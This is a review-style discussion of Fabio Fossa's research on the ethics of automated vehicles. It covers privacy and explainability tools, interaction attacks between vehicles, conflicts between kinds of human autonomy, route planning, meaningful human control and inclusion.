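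The tool also doesn't resolve the conflict that prompted it, which is that some operations a vehicle needs in order to work well use sensitive data. Engineers can make such conflicts rarer by moving processing on board. Where the conflict remains, the flowchart ends in an assessment of trade-offs between privacy and efficiency, safety or other values, with no guidance on how to weigh them. It does identify the cases that need this discussion, and the authors propose using these cases to decide where new technical solutions are most needed.

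### What to explain to passengers

For explainability, the authors start from the European experts' unexplained word "relevant". Drivers do not study mechanical engineering to get a licence. They learn enough to know when they need help, and much of what happens in the car stays obscure to them without putting them in danger. Passengers likewise do not need to know how an automated vehicle combines readings from its internal sensors, and too much information could overwhelm them. The authors propose six questions, here in short form:

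1. Which algorithms can remain opaque to users, and why?
2. Which should users be able to understand, and why?
3. What direct and indirect ways of explaining them are there?
4. What are the strengths and weaknesses of each?
5. Which one suits a given function best?
6. What knowledge and skills does it require of users?

A direct explanation gives the reasons for a decision. An indirect one might be a display that continuously shows the vehicle's status, so that passengers gradually learn how it behaves. The difference matters in an emergency, when nobody has time to read a justification.

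Explanations should also bring users' trust into line with the system's reliability. People who overtrust a system, trusting it more than its reliability warrants, may misuse it, as arguably happened in the fatal Tesla crashes of 2016 and 2018. Those who distrust it, trusting it less than it deserves, give up its benefits. Overtrust is especially dangerous in a highly automated car, where passengers can stop watching the road but may suddenly have to take over. The joint paper keeps "trust", the usual word in research on automation, although Fossa had preferred "reliance".

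The questions come in a sensible order, but the first two are the hardest, and the authors postpone the criteria for answering them. They suggest starting from the risk of harm, which would distinguish a braking decision from a reading of engine temperature, but many functions fall between these. To answer the fifth question, designers would have to test displays on users, because a clear display might make people trust a vehicle more without making it more reliable.

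### Why the tools are not checklists

In 2017 Fossa criticised ethicists who reduce moral thinking to procedures, but in 2022 he co-wrote a paper that included flowcharts. The paper addresses the apparent conflict: "Ethics cannot be substituted by checklists or flowcharts." Its authors present the tools as a way to structure discussion and support moral judgment, not as a problem-solving procedure. They also reject technological solutionism, the belief that good design alone can bring technology into line with moral values, because laws, institutions and company cultures matter as well.

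This fits the supporting role Fossa allowed procedures in 2017. Whether procedures support judgment or replace it will depend on who uses the tools. A company could rush through the six questions in an afternoon, and the authors offer no safeguard against this except a warning.

They call the tools preliminary and present them mainly as evidence that the approach is productive. The evidence is useful but modest. It shows that philosophers and engineers working together could turn general recommendations into specific questions. But the paper reports no trial in a design project, so it gives no evidence that a team using the tools would build a better vehicle, or even notice more problems, than a team that only read the European report.

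The authors also raise the objection that a team examining functions one by one may overlook problems that arise from how the functions interact. They reply that a proper technical description of a function includes its connections with others. They accept that some problems would still go unnoticed and recommend an additional analysis of the whole system.

The Politecnico's record for Fossa and colleagues lists ten Scopus citations, which shows some academic interest but not whether anyone has used the tools in design. The clearest continuation of this work came from the same group.

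### The volume edited with Cheli

Fossa and Cheli (2023), in *Connected and Automated Vehicles*, collected ten chapters by philosophers, engineers and other specialists, aiming to integrate their disciplines rather than just place them side by side. Much of the book is about how hard it is to apply the European report. Fossa and Cheli warn that its guidelines could never be put into practice, that people might feel morally satisfied once they have drafted a list of principles, and that engineers might dismiss the list as inapplicable.

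Fossa co-wrote five of the chapters, and three of these return to topics from the 2022 paper. He and Santoni de Sio write about human autonomy. He, Matteo Matteucci, Simone Mentasti and Viola Schiaffonati examine how to make a vehicle's perception of its surroundings explainable. Stefano Arrigoni, Fossa and Cheli discuss privacy and cybersecurity weaknesses that can emerge when a communication system develops from a prototype into a product, and conclude that ethical work should begin at the outset. Timing therefore matters for the privacy flowchart too, since a team that waits for the finished product may find it costly to move processing on board.

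Fossa's other two chapters cover inclusive interfaces and attacks by one automated vehicle on another. Among the outside contributors, Sven Nyholm writes on gaps in responsibility, and Katherine Evans and colleagues propose an algorithm for unavoidable collisions. The last three chapters are more theoretical and include one by Simona Chiodo on idealisation.

The editors write that most chapters raise more questions than they answer, and that "applicability remains a puzzle to crack". They still think a realistic measure of the difficulty is useful to policymakers, which is fair, given how often promoters present automated driving as a benefit that will arrive by itself.

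### Interaction attacks

The chapter on attacks led to a second one, in a collection on deception in autonomous transport. *Interaction Attacks as Deceitful Connected and Automated Vehicle Behaviour* (Fossa, Paparusso and Braghin, 2024) examines a risk that engineers could miss by checking each function separately. Luca Paparusso and Francesco Braghin also work in the Politecnico's mechanical engineering department.

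Most known cyberattacks on vehicles interfere with software or sensors. In an interaction attack, the targeted vehicle works as its designers intended. The attacker knows how it reacts to other traffic and uses a second vehicle to provoke a series of ordinary reactions that together put the target in a dangerous position. The paper's simulation shows that such an attack is possible in principle, but not how likely it is on real roads.

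They find a precedent in Norbert Wiener, who described how a mongoose fights a snake. The mongoose feints to draw the snake into striking, then attacks when the snake is exposed. Wiener thought machines could learn to compete this way. Transport researchers are already familiar with a milder form of the problem, in which pedestrians who know that automated cars will always stop for them may start to step into the road without looking.

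Words such as "deceive" and "intention" can cause the confusion that Fossa criticised in his work on semantic extension, so the authors define deception in machines without reference to beliefs. A driving system is deceived when someone deliberately causes a mismatch between its data and the actual situation. In the moral sense, the people who deploy the attacking vehicle deceive those who built or use the other vehicle expecting it to be safe. Engineers should therefore try to reduce the mismatch, while moral and legal measures should address the people responsible.

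The definition fits tampering with sensors better than it fits interaction attacks. A targeted vehicle may have accurate data about the other vehicle's position and speed, but wrongly predict its next move because the designers assumed that other traffic would try to avoid collisions. The authors could make the definition cover this case by counting such predictions as part of the system's data. Doing so would also make the engineers' task harder, since better sensors would not remove the mismatch. They would have to design vehicles that can cope with road users who act in bad faith without treating every awkward manoeuvre as an attack.

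## Human autonomy and the automated car

The privacy flowchart and the questions about explanations each deal with one function of a vehicle. In *Ethics of Driving Automation*, Fossa (2023) asks more generally what happens to the moral side of driving when a machine drives. The monograph's opening chapter relates the ethics of driving to artificial agency. Other chapters cover safety, including new risks from automation, and privacy, surveillance and manipulation. Fossa also discusses moral judgment, unavoidable collisions, control, responsibility and sustainability.

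Fossa's premise is that driving is a moral activity when people do it. For example, Santoni de Sio and Fossa write in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy* (2023) that a driver's style can express respect for others or concern for the environment, and that reckless driving is a moral failing because the driver controls the vehicle. If the car sets its own distance from cyclists, someone other than the driver has decided how careful to be.

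In the monograph, Fossa asks whether such a car would be moral in the way people are, or only in a similar but different way. This is the question behind functional ethics, and his conclusion that automated vehicles "will not take the high road for us" fits that theory. People remain responsible for where the technology leads, so they cannot expect automation alone to make roads safer or cleaner.

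### Two meanings of autonomy

According to the European report, respecting people's autonomy means letting them decide about their own movements and pursue their own idea of a good life. Fossa (2022) argues in *Autonomy and Automation* that these two demands favour different kinds of car, and calls this a "conflict of autonomies".

In later papers, Fossa explains the difference with a classification by the traffic psychologist John Michon. Operational decisions concern the pedals and the steering wheel, tactical decisions concern manoeuvres such as overtaking, stopping and giving way, and strategic decisions concern the journey, including where to go and why. Fossa mostly associates deciding about one's movements with the operational and tactical levels, and the good life with the strategic level.

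Even simple automation, such as a speed limiter that the driver cannot override in an emergency, restricts control over driving. In a fully automated car, the passenger could at most enter preferences in advance, and Fossa doubts that this is enough. He concludes that control over driving is a reason to prefer partial or conditional automation, in which a person and a system share the task. Assistance can even strengthen a driver's autonomy. *Autonomia, automazione, mediazione* (Fossa 2024) gives the example of a system that keeps distracted drivers below a speed limit they have set for themselves.

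Full automation serves the good life better than shared control does. People who cannot drive because of age or disability could travel alone, and everyone else could use the travel time for other things. People could also worry less about distance when choosing where to live and work. Shared control provides none of these benefits, because the user must supervise the car and be able to take over in an emergency.

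A designer who has to choose one level of automation faces the conflict, but many users would not. People who cannot drive have no control over driving to lose. People who can drive could own a fully automated car that still has a steering wheel, and decide before each trip whether to use it. Santoni de Sio and Fossa allow for such solutions when they suggest looking beyond the standard levels of automation. The conflict would return if manual driving became illegal or too expensive to insure, which becomes more likely as automated cars improve.

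Conditional automation is a poor compromise. In the standard classification, from the engineering association SAE, a conditionally automated car does all the driving in certain conditions, and a person must take over when alerted. While the system is on, the user has no more say in overtaking than a passenger does, yet must stay ready to intervene. Fossa's case for shared control is stronger for driver assistance, where the person is still driving.

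### Meaningful human control

Fossa draws on the theory of meaningful human control to support users' control. Santoni de Sio and the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven set out the theory in 2018 and proposed two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people concerned, and at least one person involved in designing or operating it must understand what it can do and recognise their responsibility for it. A car that slows outside a school because its designers wanted to protect children could meet both conditions even if no one on board brakes.

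The theory therefore doesn't favour drivers in particular. Santoni de Sio and Fossa acknowledge in a footnote that it requires a human to be in control, but not necessarily the driver. Fossa himself concludes only that if certain decisions belong to users, cars should let users make them. He still has to establish which decisions those are. He suggests that automating the distance from cyclists might restrict the user's autonomy, but this distance matters more to the cyclist than to the person in the car. A driver can reasonably object to the system's choice of distance only if they want to leave more room.

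Keeping a person responsible while the car drives may also be difficult. In a Delft doctoral thesis, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) argues that operators will feel responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If that is right, a car cannot both keep its user responsible and let them relax on the same journey, which supports Fossa's view that control and free time conflict.

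### Choosing the route

Route planning is a more ordinary case. In their 2022 paper on putting the European recommendations into practice, Fossa and colleagues assume that the passenger will always set the destination, and ask who should choose the route.

They find strong reasons to leave route planning to the system. If cars plan their routes and share them, each can better predict what the others will do, which makes manoeuvres safer and reduces the computing they require. A traffic centre could direct cars around congestion, and the cars could take the routes that use the least energy.

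However, the planner optimises only what its programmers have included. The authors imagine a passenger whose route would pass close to her former partner's house, when she doesn't want to go anywhere near it. Another route might cross a private area where someone collects data about passengers without their knowledge. For a function of this kind, the authors propose four questions, here in short form:

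1. Should the function remain under the user's control if a highly automated car is to respect personal autonomy?
2. What would it mean for the user to be in control of it?
3. How would this affect the other benefits that people expect from automated cars, such as free time, safety, better traffic management and inclusion?
4. Is it feasible in a highly automated car?

They only outline their answers. The European experts recommend that users be able to choose routes, so the answer to the first question seems to be yes. Offering passengers several routes would respect their autonomy, but it would make traffic less predictable and the interface more complicated.

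The passenger in the example only needs to exclude a street, and the system can optimise the rest of the route. Letting her do so doesn't make the car less predictable, provided other cars receive its route. The main drawbacks are added congestion and energy use, which stay small unless many passengers exclude the same roads. Her request also creates a privacy problem, because the streets a person avoids can reveal a lot about them. Under the paper's privacy maxim, the car should store that information on board.

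In *Artificial intelligence and human autonomy*, Fossa (2024) returns to route planning and explains why such functions deserve attention. Philosophers had mostly discussed autonomy in automated cars in general terms, or in connection with algorithms that would distribute harm in an unavoidable crash. He objects, fairly, that this teaches engineers little about the cars they are building. He still finds some use for the crash debate, because the settings of a crash algorithm, like those of a route planner, may fail to match the user's values.

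A driver can ignore the advice of an ordinary navigation system, but an automated car also follows the route it has computed. Fossa assesses the effect on autonomy using three conditions from the philosopher John Danaher. People must be able to choose suitable means to their ends, have an adequate range of options, and be free from coercion and manipulation. A route planner with live traffic data can get hurried passengers to their destination faster than they could get there themselves, and it lets people reach a hospital in a city they don't know. But a company could also route passengers past shops to advertise to them. Fossa had discussed such manipulation in the monograph, along with the danger that authorities could use location data to watch a car's owner.

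Fossa thinks letting passengers set their own criteria would help, but their preferences change with circumstances. Someone who normally avoids a neighbourhood she considers unsafe may want to go straight through it in an emergency. If she were driving, she would just take that route. He concludes that engineers probably cannot eliminate such trade-offs from automated driving.

His objection works well against preferences that passengers enter in advance, but less well against a car that accepts instructions during the journey. A passenger who can tell the car to turn left doesn't need to have foreseen the situation. She still has to notice where the car is going, but she may be asleep or working, and being free to do so is one of the main reasons for having an automated car.

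Fossa also accepts that other values may sometimes have to take priority over autonomy. The more control passengers have over their routes, the less a traffic centre can do to reduce congestion and emissions. But central traffic management carries risks too, including surveillance and cyberattacks. Fossa calls for a clear ranking of the values involved but does not propose one, so an engineer would still not know how much extra congestion to accept in order to give passengers a choice.

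### Public decisions about transport

Someone needs the authority to settle such conflicts, so Santoni de Sio and Fossa add another kind of autonomy, people's ability to influence public decisions about transport. They return to the example of unavoidable crashes, where some philosophers would let users decide how their cars distribute harm. Together, these choices could systematically put more of the risk on cyclists or elderly people, who had no say in the settings. Santoni de Sio and Fossa suggest that a parliament or government should have the final authority instead.

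They apply the same reasoning to inclusion. If manufacturers develop automated driving mainly for wealthy, able-bodied customers, the people who most need it are unlikely to benefit. They also use an example from David Collingridge, who studied the social control of technology, in which citizens were asked which route a new road should take but not whether they needed the road. On this view, the public should be able to ask whether it needs automated cars at all.

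This is a good argument for public control over crash settings, which affect everyone on the road. But having a say in a decision is different from being free to decide for oneself. Public deliberation can make central traffic management legitimate, but a citizen who votes against it and loses still cannot choose her car's route.

### Mediation and inclusion

In the Italian paper, Fossa explains why better design will not remove the conflict. He uses the idea of technological mediation, from the philosophers Don Ihde and Peter-Paul Verbeek. On this view, technologies shape how people act on and experience their values, strengthening some aspects of an experience and weakening others. Full automation helps people pursue their goals in life but reduces their control over the vehicle, while partial automation can support their control but leaves them with the work of driving. Fossa thinks people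 should acknowledge this conflict and learn to manage it.

He contrasts this with the hype around automated cars, which presents moral benefits as side effects of adoption. Inclusion is his main example. He argues that a car designed for the average customer excludes everyone else as much as a manually driven car does. Designers have to start from the needs of particular groups, which costs more than selling everyone the same model.

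In *Autonomy-Enhancing Technologies?*, Fossa (2026) makes this criticism his main subject. He rejects the claim that automated vehicles by themselves would give disabled, elderly and young people more autonomous mobility, and argues that supporting human autonomy through transport is unavoidably a social and political task. He thinks the claim rests on a misconception of the vehicles' "autonomy", presumably the confusion between two senses of the word that he criticised in 2021. In *Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)*, Chiodo (2021) also asked how people came to describe technologies with a word that Kant chose for something essentially human.

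Fossa is right that automation is not enough for everyone, since wheelchair users need a ramp and blind passengers need a way to find the car. But he goes too far in saying that a standard automated car excludes as much as a manual one. The law may bar people with epilepsy from driving even though they can ride in an ordinary car without difficulty. So can many older people who have given up driving because of slow reactions, and adults who never learned. Full automation would remove their main obstacle without any special design, although the price might still exclude them. Fossa accepts that full automation combined with suitable design could greatly extend the autonomy of people who cannot drive, so he disagrees with careful defenders of automated cars less than his criticism of the hype suggests.

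He recommends placing the discussion within a broader ethics of transport. This would change the comparison, since a town that wants to help people who cannot drive could also consider accessible buses or subsidised taxis. The Italian paper ends with this recommendation but does not develop it.

### Safety and driverless taxis

Fossa and colleagues also mention the safety argument for full automation, that human intervention makes roads more dangerous because people are unpredictable and slow to react.

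If automated cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, control over driving becomes harder to defend as a matter of personal autonomy, because people who insist on driving expose others to more risk. But crash figures don't measure whether disabled, elderly or young people can use the cars, so they would neither support nor refute Fossa's claims about inclusion.

Driverless taxis would change the argument about control. In his analysis of route planning, Fossa assumes that users own their cars, and he notes that shared vehicles would raise different problems. Taxi passengers already leave the driving to someone else, so they lose less control when a machine replaces the driver. They may, however, lose the ability to ask for a different route, since a driverless taxi can respond to such requests only if the company has provided for them.

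Taxi passengers would also depend on the company and its regulators. Suppose a regulator barred a company's driverless taxis from motorways after a dangerous incident, and the company then suspended motorway rides everywhere. Passengers in other places would lose those rides without a say in either decision, and someone who cannot drive might have no other way to make the journey. This example supports Fossa's view that better vehicles alone cannot secure people's autonomy.
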